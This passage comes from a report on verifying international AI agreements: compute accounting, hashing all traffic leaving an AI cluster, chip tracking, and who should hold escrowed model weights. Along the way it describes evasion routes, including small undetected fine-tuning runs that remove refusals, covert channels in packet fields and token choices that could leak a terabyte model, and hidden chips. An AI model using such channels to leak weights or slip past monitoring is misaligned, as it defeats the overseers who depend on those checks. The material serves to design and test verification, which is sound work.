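Small specialised models, small deployments of a powerful model and most fine-tuning fall below that scale. Suppose someone at Example Labs uses 100 chips for two weeks to train Heron 2.0 not to refuse dangerous requests. This takes 33,600 chip-hours, or 0.2% of the month's capacity. The inspectors could confirm that all three declared models match their registered hashes and that the accounts balance to within 1%, and still have no record of the altered checkpoint.

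The company could then serve the altered model to a handful of people on a few more chips. Baker and colleagues concede that an advanced model may not need a large deployment to be dangerous. Certificates from the chips or taps on their connections might reveal this use, because they record code and data directly. Power sensors probably wouldn't, and there might be no whistleblower, because only a few people would need to know.

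The size of the training jobs that inspectors can detect also affects what a treaty can require. Inspectors might confirm that 90% of a model's training data complied with a rule, but training on the remaining 10% could be too small a job to detect. A state could also keep just below the threshold on its declared chips and do the rest of the training on undeclared ones, so Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each group of chips at half the total that the treaty allows.

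### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

A secret model is of little use to its owner if neither the weights nor the answers can leave the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., June 2026) describes a design that would hash all the data passing between an AI cluster and the outside world. Inspectors would receive the hashes, and the operator would keep the data.

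Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, with one token of an answer in each packet. The cluster sends one answer of 120 tokens, followed by another of 70. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If the inspectors challenge that hash, the operator has to bring both requests and both answers to a secure verification facility. The facility hashes the 150 packets again to check that the operator has supplied the original data, and re-runs the declared model to see whether it gives the same answers.

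If an undeclared model had produced the answers, the declared model wouldn't reproduce them, and the hash would stop the operator from substituting other answers. Inspectors would challenge only a random sample of the hashes.

The hashing device sits at the boundary of the cluster. The inspectors worry that the operator will smuggle data past it, while the operator worries that the inspectors will use it to steal secrets. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, each side relies on different components and can check the other's. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends to the inspectors, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that the inspectors receive nothing else.

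Packets also contain technical fields, such as port numbers, in which an operator could hide a message. The device overwrites these fields with random numbers that neither side controls. To generate each one, both sides commit to a number and then reveal it. They combine the two numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If the operator has 1011 and the inspectors have 0110, the result is 1101. As long as one side chose at random, the other can't control the result. The device also sends packets on a fixed schedule so that an operator can't encode a message in the gaps between them.

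A short text is easy to guess from its bare hash, as is the unaltered public model described at the beginning. If each hash covered a packet with one token, inspectors could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens, compare the results, and read every answer. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing many packets together.

One proposal estimates the storage needed for a cluster of 100,000 chips that produces 200 million tokens a second. If every token travelled in its own 200-byte packet, a year's output would take up 1,260 petabytes (1.26 million terabytes). The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, which the proposal estimates is under 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Combining tokens and compressing the data could reduce the storage needed by several orders of magnitude.

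The biggest leak would be through the answers. If the facility tolerates small differences when it re-runs a model, the operator can choose among the tolerated tokens to encode a secret message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate a leak of 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in a little over two days. Bit-identical re-execution would nearly eliminate this leak if the operator logged the conditions of each run.

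The device limits what leaves the cluster, but a secret job can still run inside. Such a job might need to send out only a short result, such as which of two chemical designs works better. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore combine the device with compute accounting and taps on the internal network. The design also works only if the operator has no hidden radio or cable, which inspectors would have to check by other means.

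Cankaya and colleagues haven't yet built the hardware. They report that a simulation written in Python handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/2,500 of the capacity of one typical data centre link. They argue that existing network equipment does the individual tasks at full speed, and that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. They also say the design still needs testing, including by security experts who try to defeat it.

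### Hidden chips

All these checks apply only to declared data centres, so a state could evade them by building another one in secret. Shavit proposes tracking chips from the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. An international body would record each chip's serial number and owner, and inspectors would ask owners to show them randomly chosen chips. An owner who had secretly passed on one of those chips would be unable to show it.

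Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Several groups of 5,000 chips might do the work of one large data centre that satellites would notice. Inspectors would still have to find the chips sold before tracking began. Baker and colleagues think inspectors may be able to trace many of these, but don't claim they could find them all.

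Even a small error in the directory could matter. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data centre chips in 2023. An error of one per cent of that number would be almost 40,000 chips, many more than the thousands that their framework is meant to detect.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspections and walkthroughs in which an auditor directs the camera to verify where restricted chips are. It suggests that governments could test such methods on chip exports before they need them for an AI agreement. However, a buyer who wants more American chips has a reason to cooperate that a state hiding a military project does not.

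Baker and colleagues add that a secret project depends on everyone involved keeping it secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, not counting the builders and suppliers of data centres. Hiding a data centre underwater, for example, might require one of the few companies with experience of building there. But a state can choose and watch its staff carefully, and as AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people will need to know about the project.

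### Untrusted hardware and stolen secrets

A state is unlikely to believe a rival's assurance that its chips keep accurate records, especially if the rival also designed them. Baker and colleagues report that in 2024 researchers discovered 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's enclave and related security technologies. Manufacturers can't fix some hardware flaws after production, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

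Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its protections, but argues that most such attacks leave physical damage, which inspectors could find by examining a random sample of chips. Checking for damage wouldn't reveal a flaw that the manufacturer built in. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for such flaws by taking sample chips apart layer by layer and comparing them with the published design, which would be slow, expensive and difficult.

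They find it more promising to move the checks to separate devices, which both sides could inspect and which needn't compete on speed. But separate devices have to infer what a chip is doing, so they have a larger margin of error. The fingerprinting device is designed not to rely on any one shared processor, but both sides still have to accept the facility that re-runs the models.

The operator fears that inspectors will steal its models. Shavit and Baker and colleagues would keep the data inside the trusted cluster and let out only a small amount of information, such as whether a model complied. A thousand yes-or-no answers take up 125 bytes, while a large model's weights can take up 2 terabytes, so nobody could copy the weights that way. But an inspector who chose questions well could still learn something valuable from a few bits, such as whether a model was trained on a particular kind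 of military data.

The operator would therefore want to know the questions in advance, while the inspectors, like the evaluators in the Gemini pilot, would want to keep some of them secret. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some tests and withholding others. The operator could insist that even the secret tests return only an agreed number of bits. The operator would also have to bring its real weights to the cluster, so both sides would need to agree on who guards them there.

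## Who would hold the weights

A registered hash can settle a dispute only if somebody still has the weights it was computed from. Suppose a customer complains in November about an answer that Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, gave in April. The registry lists the hash 81de for the April checkpoint. If Example Labs has deleted those files, nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash, and a second training run would almost certainly produce different ones.

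Storing the weights would be cheap. The provider with 204 checkpoints a year would need at most 408 terabytes if each took up 2 terabytes. Baker and colleagues quote a 2024 price of $90 for a 2-terabyte drive, so drives for one copy of a year's checkpoints would cost about $18,000. To rerun a model exactly, the holder also needs its tokenizer, serving software and settings, and access to the same type of chip.

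It is harder to decide who should keep the copy. The table compares five possible holders, assuming that nobody has encrypted the files.

| Holder | Theft | Loss | Withholding | Misuse | Who can run the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Adds no new target | Can delete evidence and call it an accident | Likely if the files would incriminate it | Can already use the model as it likes | The developer |
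| Cloud provider | By its staff or intruders | May delete the copy when the contract ends | May protect a large customer | May copy a competitor's model | The provider and the developer |
| Regulator | By spies or insiders, who would find many companies' models in one place | May store the files badly | May cite national security | May use the model for spying or cyberattacks | The government |
| Private escrow agent | By its staff or intruders | May go bankrupt | May side with whoever pays its fees | May sell access | The agent, if it has enough chips |
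| Store sealed by rival parties | By whoever controls the building | Either party may destroy it in a crisis | Either party can refuse to open it | Requires both parties or a broken seal | Both parties together |

### The developer

Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised this as going beyond anything seen at other AI labs.

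Anthropic's reasons for promising to keep model weights include research on old models, users' attachment to them, and the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences. They don't include settling disputes, and Anthropic hasn't promised to register hashes or let an outsider check the files. The promise may also not cover some important checkpoints. A snapshot that UK AISI tests before a release isn't itself a released model, and Anthropic's staff may never use it much, so the company could keep its promise and still delete the weights behind a published safety test.

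A developer can preserve a model without keeping it available to customers. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 30 November 2026 as the retirement date of Claude Sonnet 4.5, two months after the company announced the retirement. Requests to a retired model fail on the platforms that Anthropic operates, but Amazon Bedrock and Google's own service set their own retirement dates. Anthropic says the cost of serving models to the public rises roughly in line with the number of models. Once the last platform has dropped a model, a customer who wants to reproduce an old answer depends on Anthropic to run the model.

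If a regulator has the hash, the developer can't pass off a better-behaved checkpoint as the old one, but the developer can still claim to have lost the files. The law could discourage this by penalising a missing file as heavily as a false registry entry. A regulator could also use keyed hashes, as in Nevada's slot machine inspections, to check that the developer still has the weights. If an evaluator prepared 120 keys during the test, the regulator could check once a month for ten years.

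### The cloud provider

A cloud provider that hosts a model has its weights on its machines, so it can check them before the model goes into service. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) propose such a check in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, as part of a scheme in which a public trust would license training data to AI developers for a share of their revenue. The trust would rerun selected parts of a model's training to verify that the developer had used only the trust's data. It would then send a hash of the final weights to the developer's cloud provider, which would check the weights against it.

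When the developer sets up its service, the cloud provider hashes the model's files and compares the result with the registered hash. If they differ, the provider refuses to deploy the model and notifies the trust, which starts regulatory action.

Chan and colleagues assume that the cloud provider is a trusted third party. Google is not a third party when it runs Gemini on its own cloud, and even an independent provider may hesitate to refuse service to one of its largest customers. The check also misses any second model the developer serves from machines rented elsewhere.

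The scheme doesn't work if the developer owns its hardware. If the trust has a copy of the weights, it can instead send a secret set of unusual inputs to the public service and compare the probabilities of the candidate tokens with those from its own copy. Developers sometimes add noise or watermarks to their models' outputs to prevent copying, so the trust would need to know how.

Chan and colleagues see little that the trust can do if only the developer has the final weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) offers a slightly more hopeful assessment of whether outsiders could detect significant changes to the weights from a model's answers, but calls for more research on the limits of these techniques. Providers can also make it harder to compare a model's answers. For example, the latest version of Anthropic's interface no longer lets users adjust how randomly the model picks tokens.

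A cloud provider can store weights without being able to read them. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model inside an enclave and publishes a policy stating which versions of the model, software and system prompt are approved. Whoever releases the decryption key then controls the weights.

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that runs AI systems in enclaves, published the Weight Custody Manifest, a proposed standard for releasing such keys. A key broker gives the key only to hardware that proves it meets the developer's conditions. OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on real chips, but the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence and a placeholder key (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The standard is meant to protect developers from their customers.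 Access can end if the conditions change, so a regulator that relied on a customer's copy might no longer be able to open it.

### A regulator

A regulator with its own copy of the weights could rerun the model to check a disputed answer without asking permission. It could also test an old checkpoint for a danger that nobody had thought of when the model was new. The government institutes that test models before release can't do this, because the weights stay with the developers.

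But a store with every large developer's models would attract the world's best-funded thieves, and nobody could recall the copies they took.

The government might also want to use the models itself. Chan and colleagues worry that a government could press their trust to hand over data for an intelligence service's model. Finished weights would be more tempting because they need no further training. To protect the trust, they suggest giving it the kind of independence central banks have and funding it from developers' payments as well as from the state. A regulator that stored weights would need at least as much protection.

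### A private escrow agent

North Carolina already requires voting machine companies to deposit their source code, executable code, build scripts and full documentation with an independent private agent approved by the State Board of Elections (North Carolina General Assembly, *§ 163-165.9A. Voting systems*). The companies must also report any change to the deposited items.

The company's chief executive swears that the deposited material matches the material in use, and must make sure this remains true. Wilfully violating these duties is a felony, as is substituting code in an operating voting system without notice. The Board can add a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation.

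The North Carolina General Assembly's *§ 163-165.7. Voting systems* lets the state elections board, the state's technology department, the county that bought the system and the state chairs of the recognised political parties examine the source code that a voting-system company has deposited with an agent. Each can appoint up to three people to do this, but none of the company's competitors. Under the state's rules, these people read the code on computers with no network connection for at most ten business days, and the company's representatives may supervise. If the company enters bankruptcy or fails to maintain the software as agreed, the agent gives the source code to the county, which can keep using it for the rest of the contract.

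These access rules would suit AI weights, because they let parties that distrust one another examine the same files. The assurance that the deposited files match those on the machines is weaker, since it relies on an executive's oath. Neither statute requires anyone to compare hashes of the deposited and installed files. An AI escrow agent should at least hash the files it receives and check the result against the registry.

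The bankruptcy rule, under which an escrow agent releases a failed developer's code to its customers, is a poor model for AI. A county needs its voting software for the next election, and the code has little value to a thief. If an escrow agent gave a failed AI developer's weights to every customer, thousands of copies could be circulating within days.

A developer could encrypt its weights before depositing them, so that a dishonest employee of the agent couldn't sell usable copies. But then the agent couldn't tell whether it had received Heron 1.2 or 800 gigabytes of random numbers. To check, somebody would have to decrypt the deposit once and hash the contents, preferably inside an enclave.

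### Releasing the weights later

In August 2026 Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed an escrow that would end with the public release of the weights. The proposal has three steps:

1. The developer includes a hash in the identifier of every snapshot it deploys, and runs the model in a way that lets others replay its answers exactly.
2. An enclave records the tests reported in the system card, with complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and an attestation.
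3. The developer puts the identical weights in escrow, to be released on a schedule fixed in advance. The release could come, for example, once publicly available models already surpass the escrowed one on every risk that the developer tracks.

After the release, anyone could hash the weights, replay the tests and check whether the system card was accurate. Until then, the developer could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the committed model had produced particular answers. The enclave that Schnabl and colleagues built also ties a model's hash to its test results, but people who distrust the enclave have no other evidence, whereas Tang's third step would eventually give them the model itself.

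The main drawback is the delay. A false system card might go undetected until the model was obsolete, although the prospect of exposure could still deter a developer from publishing one. Somebody would also have to decide when public models had caught up, and the developer could keep arguing that they lagged behind on some risk. A fixed release date would avoid that argument, but the model might still be dangerous when that date came. Tang doesn't specify who would hold the weights until then.

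### Any three of five holders

A developer can arrange the escrow so that no single holder can open it. The developer encrypts the weights with a random key and splits the key into five shares, one for each holder. Any three holders can rebuild the key, but two together learn nothing about it. Adi Shamir published this method of splitting a key in 1979.

Suppose the key is 7 (a real one would have 256 bits). The developer picks two random numbers, here 4 and 2, and computes

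share = 7 + 4x + 2x²

with a different x for each holder. The arithmetic wraps around at 17, so the developer subtracts 17 until the result is below 17.

| Holder | x | 7 + 4x + 2x² | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| Cloud provider | 2 | 23 | 6 |
| Regulator | 3 | 37 | 3 |
| Escrow agent | 4 | 55 | 4 |
| University | 5 | 77 | 9 |

The method works because three points are enough to determine a curve of this kind, and the key is the curve's value at x = 0. If the developer refuses to cooperate, the regulator, the escrow agent and the university can still calculate

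10 × 3 − 15 × 4 + 6 × 9 = 24,

and 24 − 17 = 7. Every other group of three has its own multipliers, which depend only on the values of x. The regulator and the university can't find the key by themselves, because for each of the 17 possible keys there is exactly one curve that fits their two shares.

Allowing for missing shares is important because even experts lose keys. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an online election whose result could be decrypted only with the keys of all three trustees. One trustee lost his key, and the association had to void the election (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). It reran the election with a rule that any two of the three keys would be enough.

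Suppose each of the five holders has a 5% chance of losing its share over ten years. The chance of permanently losing the weights is 23% if opening the escrow requires all five shares, but about 0.1% if any three are enough. Likewise, a thief with a 5% chance of robbing each holder has a 23% chance of getting the key if every holder has a full copy, but about a 0.1% chance if he needs three shares. These figures assume that each loss or theft is independent of the others. That assumption could fail if a court ordered three holders in the same country to hand over their shares, or if a flaw in software used by all five exposed every share at once.

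Three holders can also block an opening by refusing to take part. The developer, its cloud provider and an agent that depends on the developer's fees might do that, so someone other than the developer should pay the agent. The regulator's government shouldn't control three shares either, or it could open the escrow alone.

Once three holders have combined their shares, the computer they use has the complete weights. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (2026), a paper about matching orders in a market, suggests a way to limit access to them. In its scheme, a committee with a split key reruns the disputed calculation and jointly signs a statement on whether the result matches, so the person who raised the dispute never receives the weights. The committee would still need an enclave or a guarded room to prevent its own members from copying them.

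### A store that rival parties seal together

Rival governments probably wouldn't trust each other's regulators or escrow agents, so they might have to guard the stored weights jointly. They would already have to do this for the trusted clusters described earlier. Baker and colleagues list both these clusters and tamper-proof server enclosures as still needing research.

They describe joint guarding in more detail for a smaller task, in which a company's employees check what the company has declared about their work. A representative of each side guards the personal computer that holds the declarations, without seeing the screen. The verifier can take away only a hash, to check that the company made the same declaration elsewhere.

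A store for weights could follow the same pattern. Each side would put its own seal on a cabinet of encrypted drives and keep part of the key. To settle a dispute, both sides would open the cabinet, load the weights into a trusted cluster and release only the agreed result. The weights themselves have to be stored because inspectors cannot examine a checkpoint after it has been deleted. Cryptographic escrow of nuclear declarations does not require a similar store, because inspectors can compare a declaration with a real site.

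The location of the cabinet determines what happens if relations break down. If a state's weights are in its rival's territory, the rival can seize the drives and try to decrypt them. If the weights stay at home, the state can destroy the evidence against it, but only by breaking the seal, which the rival would discover at its next visit. Most states would probably agree only to keep their weights at home. If one of them destroyed the evidence, inspectors would know that something was wrong without being able to prove what, much as American officials did when Russia closed its missile bases to them.

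### Keeping the requests and answers

Even with the right weights, an investigator can't rerun a disputed answer without the original request. Such requests can contain medical records or state secrets, and some AI companies let customers choose not to have their data stored. Baker and colleagues discuss this problem in an appendix on storing training data and prompts. They list five options, which a treaty could combine:

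- customers with little data simply declare that it complies with the rules
- large customers keep their own logs and supply them on request
- the provider deletes the data after a short time, perhaps days, if nothing looks wrong
- the provider encrypts the data and stores it in a secure place, or in the customer's own country
- the provider keeps only a small random sample

For the random sample, the verifier could choose from a list of hashes without seeing the data, and the provider would keep the data behind the chosen hashes. As in other random checks, the verifier would have to choose after the provider had finished its answers. Otherwise, the provider could keep duplicating an answer until the verifier picked one of the copies. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data would add only about 0.01% to the cost of running a large model.

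Short storage periods and small samples are enough to check a service as a whole, but they don't help a customer who complains in November about an answer from April. She would need her own log, and the provider could claim she had made the log up unless the provider had signed each request and answer together with the model's hash, as with the insurer's signed quotes. An investigator who had the weights matching that hash could then check whether they produced the answer.

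### Whether a second copy is worth the risk

The security argument against a second copy is that it gives thieves another place to steal the weights. Every store has its own staff and buildings, and somebody has to move the files there. If each store had a 1% chance of a theft in any year, five stores would have almost a 5% chance of at least one theft, which would be enough to expose the weights.

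Encrypting the weights and splitting the key would lower this risk. Suppose thieves have a 10% chance of stealing the encrypted drives over ten years, and the 0.1% chance calculated earlier of collecting three shares of the key. If the two thefts are independent, the chance of both is roughly one in 9,000. The developer's own servers, which have to decrypt the weights to answer users, would then be a much easier target than the escrow. The escrow would be most vulnerable during the deposit and any later opening, so both should be rare.

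Leaving the only copy with the developer avoids these risks, but it lets the audited company control the main evidence against itself. Even an honest company can lose the files in a fire or a bankruptcy. The arguments for and against a second copy are both strongest for the most capable models, because those could do the most harm if stolen and are also the ones for which investigators would most want independent evidence.

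Waiting until a model is retired to put an encrypted copy of its weights in escrow could ease this conflict. While the model is in service, the developer has its own reasons to keep the weights, and a regulator can use keyed hashes to check that it does. After retirement, the developer has less reason to keep them, and they are usually worth less to a thief because better models are available. A regulator could demand an earlier deposit after a serious incident, when the developer might want to get rid of the evidence. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, which should be enough time to make the deposit and check its hash.
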